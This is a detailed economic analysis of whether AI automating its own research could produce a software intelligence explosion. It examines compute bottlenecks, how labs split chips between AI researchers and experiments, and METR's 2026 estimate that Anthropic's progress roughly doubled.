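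Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts σ most likely between 0.83 and 1. He infers this range from an intuition about the ceiling, so it is only as reliable as that intuition. A survey of eight AI researchers gives the intuition some support. Their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. At the manufacturing σ, even unlimited labour could barely achieve that. Either the researchers overestimate the effect of talent, or compute is less of a bottleneck in AI research than capital is in manufacturing.

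With equal weights and a thousand times the labour, the formula makes progress 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83. Davidson, however, says the choice of σ within his range makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

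### Whether experiments must keep pace with the final run

Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, which Davidson regards as a serious problem for the sceptics. If a lab's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. More labour would then also increase the number of experiments, an input that was supposed to be fixed.

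More efficient algorithms don't let a lab run more useful experiments if experiments must grow with the final run and the lab uses the efficiency gain to train a better model. Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute for experiments, its final run takes 10 units, and a useful test has to be a tenth as large as the final run. Each test takes 1 unit, so the lab can run 100. If its algorithms become twice as efficient and it only wants to build the same model again, the final run takes 5 units, each test takes half a unit, and the lab can run 200 tests. But a lab in a race will probably use all 10 units to train a better model, so each test still takes 1 unit and the lab can still run only 100. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithmic advances improve training and research compute equally, so the ratio between the two stays the same.

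Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments must have fallen. If those experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it didn't. This is strong evidence against σ = 0, where hiring more people couldn't have made up for the drop in experiments. It is weaker evidence against a moderately low σ, because labs did hire many more people. The leading labs also acquired a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of experiments they could run may have fallen less. And because some innovations save more compute in larger models, bigger training runs may have kept measured efficiency rising even if labs were making fewer discoveries.

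Labs could also learn to extrapolate from smaller tests. If the lab with 100 units could learn as much from tests a thirtieth of the size of its final run, it could run 300 of them. With ten times the labour and a labour weight of 0.55, its pace at σ = 0.5 would be 4.9 instead of 2.0. Even at σ = 0, its pace would triple. The sceptics' argument depends on whether x keeps growing. A large but constant x leaves the bottleneck in place, because it raises the number of experiments today and after automation by the same factor.

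There are signs that x could grow. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and that more research could plausibly improve the method. AI researchers could also do the tedious work of training every candidate method at several sizes and comparing the trends. But small tests can miss methods that help only at large scale, and OpenAI's apparent reliance on fairly large runs suggests that its researchers hadn't solved this problem in 2024.

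Chan and colleagues also say that the limited data suggest a software-driven intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier runs grow. Those data are Whitfill and Wu's, so the problems with the assumed ratio of one third also affect this conclusion.

### Better experiments and research without them

Even if experiments have to be large, AI researchers could get more out of each chip. Davidson mentions optimizing every part of the software, designing better experiments and stopping weak ones early. Suppose, optimistically, that a lab raised the utilization of its experiment chips from 20% to 60% and stopped its experiments halfway without losing information. It could then run six times as many experiments. At σ = 0.5, its ceiling would rise from 2.2 to about 13.

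Such savings eventually run out. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that code already using a chip at 50% of its potential can improve only by a factor of two. A sixfold saving would raise the lab's ceiling once, and adding more labour would then bring the lab to the new ceiling. The saving could still matter in practice, because making research 13 times as fast, even temporarily, would be a dramatic change.

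Better judgement about which experiments to run has no such obvious limit. If nine out of ten ideas fail and a lab could recognize half of the failures in advance, it would need 5.5 tests per success instead of 10, a 1.8-fold improvement. Recognizing all of the failures would reduce this to the minimum of one test per success, a tenfold improvement. But judging ideas well may depend on having seen the results of many earlier experiments.

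Some improvements need few large training runs, or none. Davidson's examples include better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and plan its work) and a cycle in which models produce data for training their successors. He argues that a lab needs only one such route to succeed, so the bottleneck argument has to hold for all of them. In the extreme case, enough AI researchers could replace an experiment by working through a small network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson accepts that this isn't practical, and the researchers would need far more compute than the experiment.

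The argument about routes is good if the routes are true alternatives, but much weaker if progress needs several of them together. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part uses half of the compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls from 1 to 0.55, so the system becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even making that part infinitely efficient would only double the system's efficiency. They call this a growth spurt, since progress is fast until the other part accounts for most of the compute. Scaffolding may have a similar limit, because better tools can't indefinitely make up for a weaker model.

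### How a lab could measure σ

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that experts "disagree wildly" about how much millions of AI researchers would speed up progress. A lab could settle part of the disagreement by giving its teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest cheaper versions, such as varying AI labour instead of staff. The cheapest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

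The answers would be easy to interpret. Under Cobb-Douglas, multiplying the speedup from doubling researchers by the speedup from doubling compute gives the speedup from doubling both. A product below the third answer points to a σ below 1, and a product above it to a σ above 1. With a labour weight of 0.55, and if doubling both inputs doubles the pace, managers with perfect knowledge would answer:

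| σ | Twice the researchers | Twice the compute | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% faster | 29% faster | 1.78 |
| 1 | 46% faster | 37% faster | 2.00 |
| 2.5 | 52% faster | 42% faster | 2.15 |

Few managers could tell a 38% speedup from a 46% one, yet with a thousand times the labour, those two rows lead to paces of 2.2 and 45. A useful test would have to change the mix of inputs much more than twofold. A lab could do this on a small scale by giving one team ten times as many AI agents as another, with the same experiment budget, and comparing their results after a few months. The larger team should progress about twice as fast at σ = 0.5 and about five times as fast at σ = 2.5, a much easier difference to detect.

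## Dividing compute between AI researchers and their experiments

A lab pays human researchers a salary, but AI agents doing the same work run on chips, which the lab must take from experiments, final training runs or customers. The invented lab, with 60 units of compute for experiments, 10 for final runs and 30 for customers, could free 10 units for agents by cutting its experiments by a sixth or its service to customers by a third. The speedups in the previous section did not account for the compute that agents use.

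### How many researchers the chips could run

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of an automated workforce by dividing the tokens a lab can generate in a day by the tokens that make up one researcher's day of work:

10¹³ ÷ (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷, or 20 million researchers

The first number is roughly what OpenAI could generate with all its inference compute. The second comes from a set of AI research tasks on which models wrote about 500,000 tokens on average, in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow for the second number being ten times too high or too low, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

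The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which gave an estimate of 7 million workers in October 2025, counting only tasks that AI could already do. This kind of estimate measures how much work the chips could produce if the models were good enough. *AI 2027* includes a guess that OpenAI's employees each used about 800,000 tokens a day of internal research help in 2024. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, that would have equaled 1.6 extra researchers per employee, but the models of 2024 could do only a small part of a researcher's job.

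The 20 million figure also leaves no inference compute for customers. If OpenAI reserved half for them, the estimate would fall to 10 million. It would fall further if the lab had several agents attempt each task and kept the best result.

### Experiment compute per researcher

According to Fighter's World, in *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, Epoch AI's estimate assumed that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 480,000 of them for inference. That leaves about 620,000 for everything else. The table shows how much compute each researcher would get if all of those ran experiments. The human staff of 5,000 is an assumption, since Chan and colleagues say only that frontier companies employ thousands of researchers.

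| Workforce | Researchers | H100s each | Chip time each per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 5,000 | 124 | 3,000 hours |
| Agents, low estimate | 2 million | 0.31 | 7 hours |
| Agents, central estimate | 20 million | 0.031 | 45 minutes |
| Agents, high estimate | 200 million | 0.0031 | 4 minutes |

Buying more chips wouldn't give each agent more experiments if the lab kept the same split, because the number of agents would grow too. In Khatri and colleagues' study of reinforcement learning, the smallest trials took 3,500 chip-hours each. The 620,000 chips could run about 4,250 trials of that size a day, or one for every 4,700 agents.

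A lab in this position would probably run fewer agents. If it cut their number by 99%, it would still have 200,000, and the freed chips would increase its experiments by 77%. The effect on the pace of research depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments. Assuming a labour weight of 0.55, the change would raise the pace from 2.2 to 3.7 times today's if σ is 0.5, but cut it from 96 to 10 times today's if σ is 1.

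The CES formula from the previous section also gives the best split of a fixed research budget:

agent compute ÷ experiment compute = (w ÷ (1 − w))^σ × m^(σ − 1)

Here w is the labour weight and m is how many times today's research labour the lab would have if it spent the whole budget on agents. With w at 0.55 and m at 1,000, the results are:

| σ | Best share for agents | Pace with that split | Pace if agents needed no chips |
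|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 13% | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 55% | 22 | 45 |

The compute used to run agents barely reduces the speedup at σ = 0.5, because a few percent of the chips supply all the labour the experiments can use, but it halves the speedup at σ = 1. When σ is below 1, agents that need less compute should get a smaller share of the chips. If they needed only a hundredth as much compute, their best share at σ = 0.5 would fall from 3.4% to about 0.35%.

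### The allocation in AI 2027

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, has a leading lab making a similar choice. Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". It assumes that AI systems take over research during 2027 and that the lab is racing its competitors:

| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
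| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In Dean's summary, running the AI researchers takes 5% to 10% of the lab's compute. The share stays small because a larger one would produce more research labour than the experiments could use. The share for experiments grows for the same reason. Synthetic data keeps its share because post-training needs it, and Dean expects post-training to make up 95% of training compute by late 2027, with no large pre-training run that year. Customers get a smaller share because the lab delays releasing its best models and uses them for research instead. Even so, compute for customers grows from 75,000 H100-equivalents to about 2 million, because the lab's total compute grows sixtyfold.

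The forecast projects 600,000 copies of the AI researcher by late 2027, each producing 430 tokens a second. That comes to about 2.2 × 10¹³ tokens a day, or 45 million researchers by Chan and colleagues' conversion. The lab would use 5.25 million of its 15 million H100-equivalents for experiments, or 0.12 for each of those researchers. This is about four times the central estimate above, but a thousandth of what each of the 5,000 human researchers had.

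Dean's split gives agents 15% of the compute they share with experiments. In the CES formula, with the same labour weight and a starting staff of 5,000, that split is best if σ is about 0.8. If experiments are harder to replace than that σ implies, the best share for agents is even smaller.

The number of AI researchers a lab can run also depends on how fast each one runs. Dean works through an example with specialised inference chips equal to 100,000 H100s, running a model of 10 trillion parameters. The lab could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second by having each chip handle many copies at once. Or it could spread each instance of the model over ten chips and run only 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. The fast copies each generate tokens 30 times as quickly, but together they produce about a fifteenth as many. The extra speed is worth the lost output when each step of reasoning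 depends on the one before, but a fast agent loses much of this advantage if it has to wait a week for an experiment.

### How the allocation compares with later evidence

The forecast's totals have been close so far. Dean projected that the leading lab would spend $16 billion on compute in 2025 and $40 billion in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $16.3 billion in 2025, and the company plans to spend $50 billion in 2026. The forecast was less accurate about how compute would be divided. Dean expected the share used to serve customers to fall from 33% to 30% in 2025, but at OpenAI it rose from about 26% to about half.

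Definitions explain most of the gap between the 4% for experiments in 2024 and the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to something other than final runs. Dean counts large exploratory runs as training, whether or not they lead to a released model. Epoch AI's figures imply that final runs of released models took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute, so 33 of Dean's 40 percentage points for training would count as discovery in this report. Adding synthetic data, experiments and research agents brings discovery to 58%, not far from the 66% that Epoch AI's figures give.

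Discovery compute takes between 63% and 83% of the total in Dean's late-2027 lab, depending on how many of the trained models the lab releases. Its share therefore grows by less than half from 2024, rather than the ninefold increase implied by the rise to 35%. Much of the apparent increase in experiments would come from replacing very large runs with many smaller ones, which helps only if small runs are informative.

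Evidence on agents is harder to compare. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started below 1%. Dean's forecast for 2025, 3% of all compute, is about 4% of research compute, so OpenAI probably began 2026 well behind the forecast, although coding is only part of what research agents do. The announcement didn't give the current share, so nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI has since caught up. Anthropic's figure of 12% for AI-driven R&D in one week of July is about twice what Dean's 2026 row implies, but it may include experiments that agents launched.

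### Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability

A fixed number of chips can do more research if each agent needs less compute, or if agents can do more kinds of work. Karthik Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, treats these as separate kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can perform. Doing an already possible task better counts as efficiency, even if people would normally call it a gain in capability.

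The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed. AI progress depends on research output, and each further advance takes more research than the last. Research consists of many tasks that can't easily replace one another, so a lab can't make up for missing work on one task by doing far more of another. Tadepalli sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.61. At 0.5, the arithmetic is simpler:

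research capacity = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ X + (1 − a)² ÷ L)

L is human labour, X is the labour the chips supply, and a is the share of tasks AI can do. The formula applies until automated tasks get no more labour each than human-only ones. Beyond that point, people can help with automated tasks too, and capacity is simply L + X. With human labour set to 1, the model gives these capacities:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour of 10 | AI labour of 1,000 |
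|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 926 |

If AI can do half the tasks, a hundred times as much AI labour adds almost nothing, because people can't keep up with the other half. With only ten times as much AI labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't help, because the lab spreads the same labour over more tasks.

Tadepalli derives two conditions for a software-driven intelligence explosion from this. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the labour the chips supply. It must also more than double the amount of research the lab could do with unlimited AI labour, a maximum set by the tasks only people can do. If either condition fails, progress eventually slows.

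To calibrate for efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of growth in research input. Four pooled estimates, mostly for language models, put efficiency growth at about 2.5-fold a year. For research input, Tadepalli uses staff growth of about 2.4-fold. The result is 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold of 1.

Capability takes more steps because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time:

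1. Since 2023, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days.
2. About 46% of its growth came from better software, and the rest from more compute.
3. On METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the work that still needs people.
4. Combining these with the elasticity between tasks and the growth in staff gives a ratio of 3.45.

Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with uncertain inputs. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs are rough and come from different periods. The more reliable finding is that efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. The capability ratio depends on METR's 96 tasks having the same mix of lengths as the work inside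 a lab, which nobody has checked publicly.

The model doesn't include experiment compute. Tadepalli wanted to find out when AI labour can replace human labour, and left it to future research to model how a lab chooses to divide its chips among different uses. Tadepalli acknowledges that experiments could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

Leaving experiments out of the model can overstate the gain from running agents more efficiently. In the model, running agents ten times as efficiently gives ten times the AI labour, but a lab short of experiments would gain mostly from the freed chips. With Dean's late-2027 split, the same agents would need 0.6% of the lab's compute instead of 6%, and using the freed compute for experiments would allow only 15% more of them. The omission also affects the estimate of 1.07, because past efficiency gains depended on growth in experiments as well as staff.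 If experiments made up half of research input and grew 3.3-fold a year, the growth rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite for AI chips, the ratio would be about 0.9, below the threshold.

### What labs could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes that labs report the capital share of their research spending:

capital share = R&D compute costs ÷ total R&D spending × 100

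Labs already keep most of the necessary records because they need them for budgets and taxes. The spending figures given earlier put Anthropic's capital share at about 67% in 2025 and 79% in the third quarter of 2026. Both estimates count all staff as researchers and leave out other research costs, and the second assumes that two thirds of the compute bill was for R&D. The increase could mean that agents are doing more of the work. But larger training runs would also raise the share, as would the short-term contracts that made Anthropic's compute more expensive that quarter.

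The capital share also doesn't distinguish compute for agents from compute for experiments. Two labs that each spend $20 million on staff and $80 million on compute would both report 80%, even if one spent $5 million of the compute budget on agents and the other spent $40 million. The same paper therefore also proposes a breakdown of compute by use. A lab could have one program label the jobs on its clusters and another label its agents' logs. Because the results would reveal a lot to competitors, the paper suggests that labs report them confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry totals published. A small share for agents wouldn't prove that people still do most of the research, since AI researchers use only 6% of compute in Dean's almost fully automated lab.

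Cunningham and colleagues give a longer list of the figures they want in the September 2026 version of their paper. These are the ones that bear most directly on the split:

| Input | What is public | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Total staff, growing two- to threefold a year | Headcount by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Experiments | Estimates for a few developers | Spending by research area over time |
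| Running AI researchers | No data | Spending by research area over time |
| All R&D | Estimates for single years | Yearly totals, with an index of input prices |

They need the spending shares to work out how fast research effort is growing, because their method weights each input's growth by its share of spending. If agents' share of research spending rose 100-fold in six months, from 0.05% to 5%, while everything else stayed the same, research effort would have grown by only about 5%. If the share had risen from 0.3% to 30%, effort would have grown by about 42%. OpenAI's 100-fold figure is consistent with either case.

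In Cunningham and colleagues' framework, the agents' share of research spending also determines how much a better model helps research. A one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index raises research effort by that share times a factor that compares better models with more copies of the same model. They take this factor to be 0.15 to 0.3, based partly on a 2023 study. Self-sustaining acceleration would require a gain of about 15% per point, so agents would have to take at least half of all research spending. In Dean's late-2027 lab, agents take about 7% of R&D compute, which would give a gain of 2% at most. Such a lab couldn't keep accelerating without more chips or staff, unless the factor is too low for models that can do new kinds of research. That is quite possible, since Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimate out of date. A METR note by two of them describes the whole calibration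 as a loose first draft.

Several quarters of data on agents and experiments would also help measure σ. Suppose agents became ten times cheaper to run for the same work. A lab choosing the best split would cut the ratio of agent spending to experiment spending by a factor of about three if σ is 0.5, leave it unchanged if σ is 1, and triple it if σ is 1.5. The test would work best over a period when agents got cheaper without learning to do new tasks, because new tasks would give the lab another reason to spend more on agents.

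## Checking the estimate against measured acceleration

Estimating a speedup from the formulas for research labour and experiment compute requires guesses about how much work AI does and how much that work counts. For most of 2026, outsiders had no measured speedup to compare with these estimates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provided one in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), though Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

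### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The team received no payment, only free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had sole control of its conclusions, but it worked from records and interviews and never tried the unreleased models.

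The redactions cover much of what would help here, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of its compute split between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about the split.

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compares the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025:

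| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

A factor of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress at the old rate in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed spread of task difficulty can move the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The wider range therefore better reflects the uncertainty, and at its lower end progress would have barely accelerated.

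METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which makes the later rate look faster.

The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. METR dated each one from the day most Anthropic employees could use it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to sustain.

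Progress has sped up this much before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found that progress on its own index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, roughly when labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A new training method can evidently almost double the pace. METR's baseline begins at about that date, so the 1.9-fold acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

### What METR attributes to AI and to compute

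METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) adds that METR lacked decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR believes other causes played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% describes October 2026 better than the whole year.

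Anthropic's estimates are similar. Its August 2026 Risk Report, as summarised by Benzinga (2026), said AI had made research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. METR's figures come from Anthropic's data, so this agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be.

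METR makes only two statements about compute for research, according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the economist Karthik Tadepalli's reply to METR:

1. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.
2. METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months.

The first statement doesn't cover most R&D compute. If final runs take about a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the other nine tenths could have grown faster than before while training runs stayed on their old trend. The second statement is a forecast, and it could be true just because Anthropic can buy more chips. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expected experiments to need less compute or expected Anthropic to have more.

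### Tadepalli's division of the credit

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute. The argument uses Greenblatt's formula, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for R&D compute:

1. AI makes research labour K times as productive.
2. At a constant price for compute, the lab gets the most for its money by raising R&D compute K-fold too. One percent more compute always speeds up research by 0.45%, and that 0.45% is worth K times as much once research goes K times as fast.
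3. Research then speeds up by K^0.55 × K^0.45, which equals K.
4. Because the two factors multiply, their shares are shares of the logarithm, which gives AI 55% of the speedup and compute 45%.
5. METR left 20% of the acceleration to other causes. Dividing the remaining 80% in the same proportions gives AI 44% and R&D compute 36%.

Applied to an acceleration of 1.9, the shares give these factors:

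| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help to researchers | 44% | 1.33 |
| Extra R&D compute | 36% | 1.26 |
| Other causes | 20% | 1.14 |

If Anthropic had used AI but bought no extra compute for research, its research would have gone about 1.5 times as fast as before (1.9 ÷ 1.26). With neither, it would have gone 1.14 times as fast. METR's 80% could therefore be the right answer to a different question. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the extra compute, since Anthropic had little reason to add it until AI could put it to use. On that reading, the two sides disagree only about how to assign the credit.

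The assignment still has practical consequences. If more than a third of the acceleration came from R&D compute, a legal cap on that compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests, which Tadepalli counts in favour of such caps. The assignment also affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes it, progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

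### How the split changes with its assumptions

Step 2 assumes that compute has a constant price, and Tadepalli concedes that this is probably false. To run more experiments, a lab must rent additional chips or take them from training and customers, and each further chip is likely to cost more than the last. If every doubling of R&D compute multiplies the cost of adding more by 2^θ, the lab adds less of it, and AI's share of the joint contribution is

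(0.55 + θ) ÷ (1 + θ)

When θ is 1, so that the cost doubles each time, AI gets 1.55 ÷ 2, or 78% of what AI and compute achieve together. That is 62% of the whole acceleration, after the 20% for other causes. Other assumptions give these splits:

| Assumption | AI | R&D compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main case | 44% | 36% |
| Cost of more compute rises 1.5-fold with each doubling | 57% | 23% |
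| Cost doubles with each doubling | 62% | 18% |
| Cost rises 2.5-fold with each doubling | 64% | 16% |
| Constant cost, but the lab makes a third of the best adjustment | 63% | 17% |
| Constant cost, labour weight of 0.9 | 72% | 8% |
| Constant cost, labour weight of 0.35 | 28% | 52% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's finding that AI would reach 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That 80% appears to be a share of what AI and compute achieve together, so it corresponds to the 64% in the table. AI can reach METR's full 80% in this model only if extra compute contributes nothing.

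Anthropic's costs rose because about half of its third-quarter compute bill went to more expensive short-term contracts. Even if it paid a 50% premium for the last chips it rented, that would be far less than a 2.5-fold increase. But the sales it gave up by keeping chips for research could have cost it far more than the premium.

Tadepalli finds slow reallocation less convincing. AI could reach 80% this way only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment a year into the acceleration. Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs didn't think hard about compute allocation every month. But a lab that wants more chips may still have to wait for a new data centre.

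A higher labour weight would also support METR's case, though spending data suggest a lower one. The narrower estimate of Anthropic's staff costs implies a labour weight of about 0.35 in 2025, at which AI would account for only 28% of the acceleration. Labour and compute may also be harder to substitute for each other than the formula assumes. One Anthropic researcher told METR that coding no longer held them back, only "ideas & compute". If that is typical, AI's share of the joint contribution stays below 75% in Tadepalli's calculation, even when the cost of compute quadruples with each doubling.

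### Whether Anthropic's research compute outgrew its trend

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough test of the 36% figure. Its compute was already growing very fast before October 2025, and the old pace of progress depended on that growth, so only compute growth above the old trend can help explain why progress sped up.

Anthropic's compute spending grew roughly fourfold a year from the 2023 total that You gives to the 2025 estimate. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, it grew about 4.8-fold, or 1.2 times the trend. R&D's share of spending may also have risen, from about 60% in 2025 to at most two thirds in the first half of 2026, if everything that didn't serve customers was R&D. Together, these increases put R&D compute at about 1.34 times its trend. With a weight of 0.45, that explains 20% of a 1.9-fold acceleration and leaves 60% attributable to AI.

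Even the 20% may be too high because it is based on spending. If short-term contracts cost 50% more than long-term ones and Anthropic had none a year earlier, its chip supply grew only about fourfold, in line with the trend. The remaining increase would then come from R&D's larger share of compute and explain about 7% of the acceleration.

So Anthropic seems to have raised its research compute by less than Tadepalli's main case requires, and AI's share is probably above 44%. The test is weak because the 2025 share comes from press reports of the company's projections, and because R&D compute includes final training runs and the chips that run research agents as well as experiments. Anthropic's compute growth might also have slowed in 2026 if AI hadn't made research more productive, in which case some of the fourfold growth was a response to AI.

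### What eight times as much code implies

The other inside evidence concerns what researchers produce. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain. Tom's Hardware gives further figures from the company:

- Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges.
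- It succeeded on 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- On a test of making training code run faster, the gain rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 to 52-fold with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's real training runs couldn't become 52 times as fast, because they already use too much of their chips' peak speed. The test behind the last figure must therefore start from very inefficient code.

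Kwa worked out what the eightfold increase in code implies for a researcher's total output. Kwa calls this uplift, and it is the same measure as Greenblatt's serial labor acceleration. The simplest version of the argument assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI speeds up only that half. If coding and other work combine in a Cobb-Douglas formula with equal weights, the uplift is

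8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83

One might expect the answer to depend heavily on how well code can replace other work, but it barely does, because researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. The table applies the same model to three values of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work:

| σ | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
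| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster spend less time coding, so an eightfold rise in output would require each hour of coding to have become far more productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same rise. The uplift is nearly the same in both cases.

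The line count is less reliable than the algebra. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa's central figure is 1.83, which would cut the eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to 2.1. Researchers also write low-value code they would once have skipped. Nate Rush, another METR researcher, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that code of very low value might account for a further factor of about two. Together, these two factors would cut the eightfold increase to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6.

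Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain the recent growth. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. This excludes any help with reading, planning or judging results, so the total could be higher.

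### Which uplift fits the measured acceleration

The uplift needed to explain METR's result depends on the labour weight and on how compute changed. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, either directly or by making more compute worth buying, it sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.67. In Greenblatt's formula, two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms, so research itself must have gone about twice as fast: (1.67 − 0.33) ÷ 0.67 = 2.0.

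| Labour weight | Uplift needed if R&D compute stayed on trend | Uplift needed if R&D compute rose in step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

Kwa's estimate of 2.5 lies between the two columns in the middle row, which would fit a partial increase in compute. The estimate is also several months older than METR's assessment. Code output was still growing quickly when Anthropic published its data, so the uplift in October could have been 3.5.

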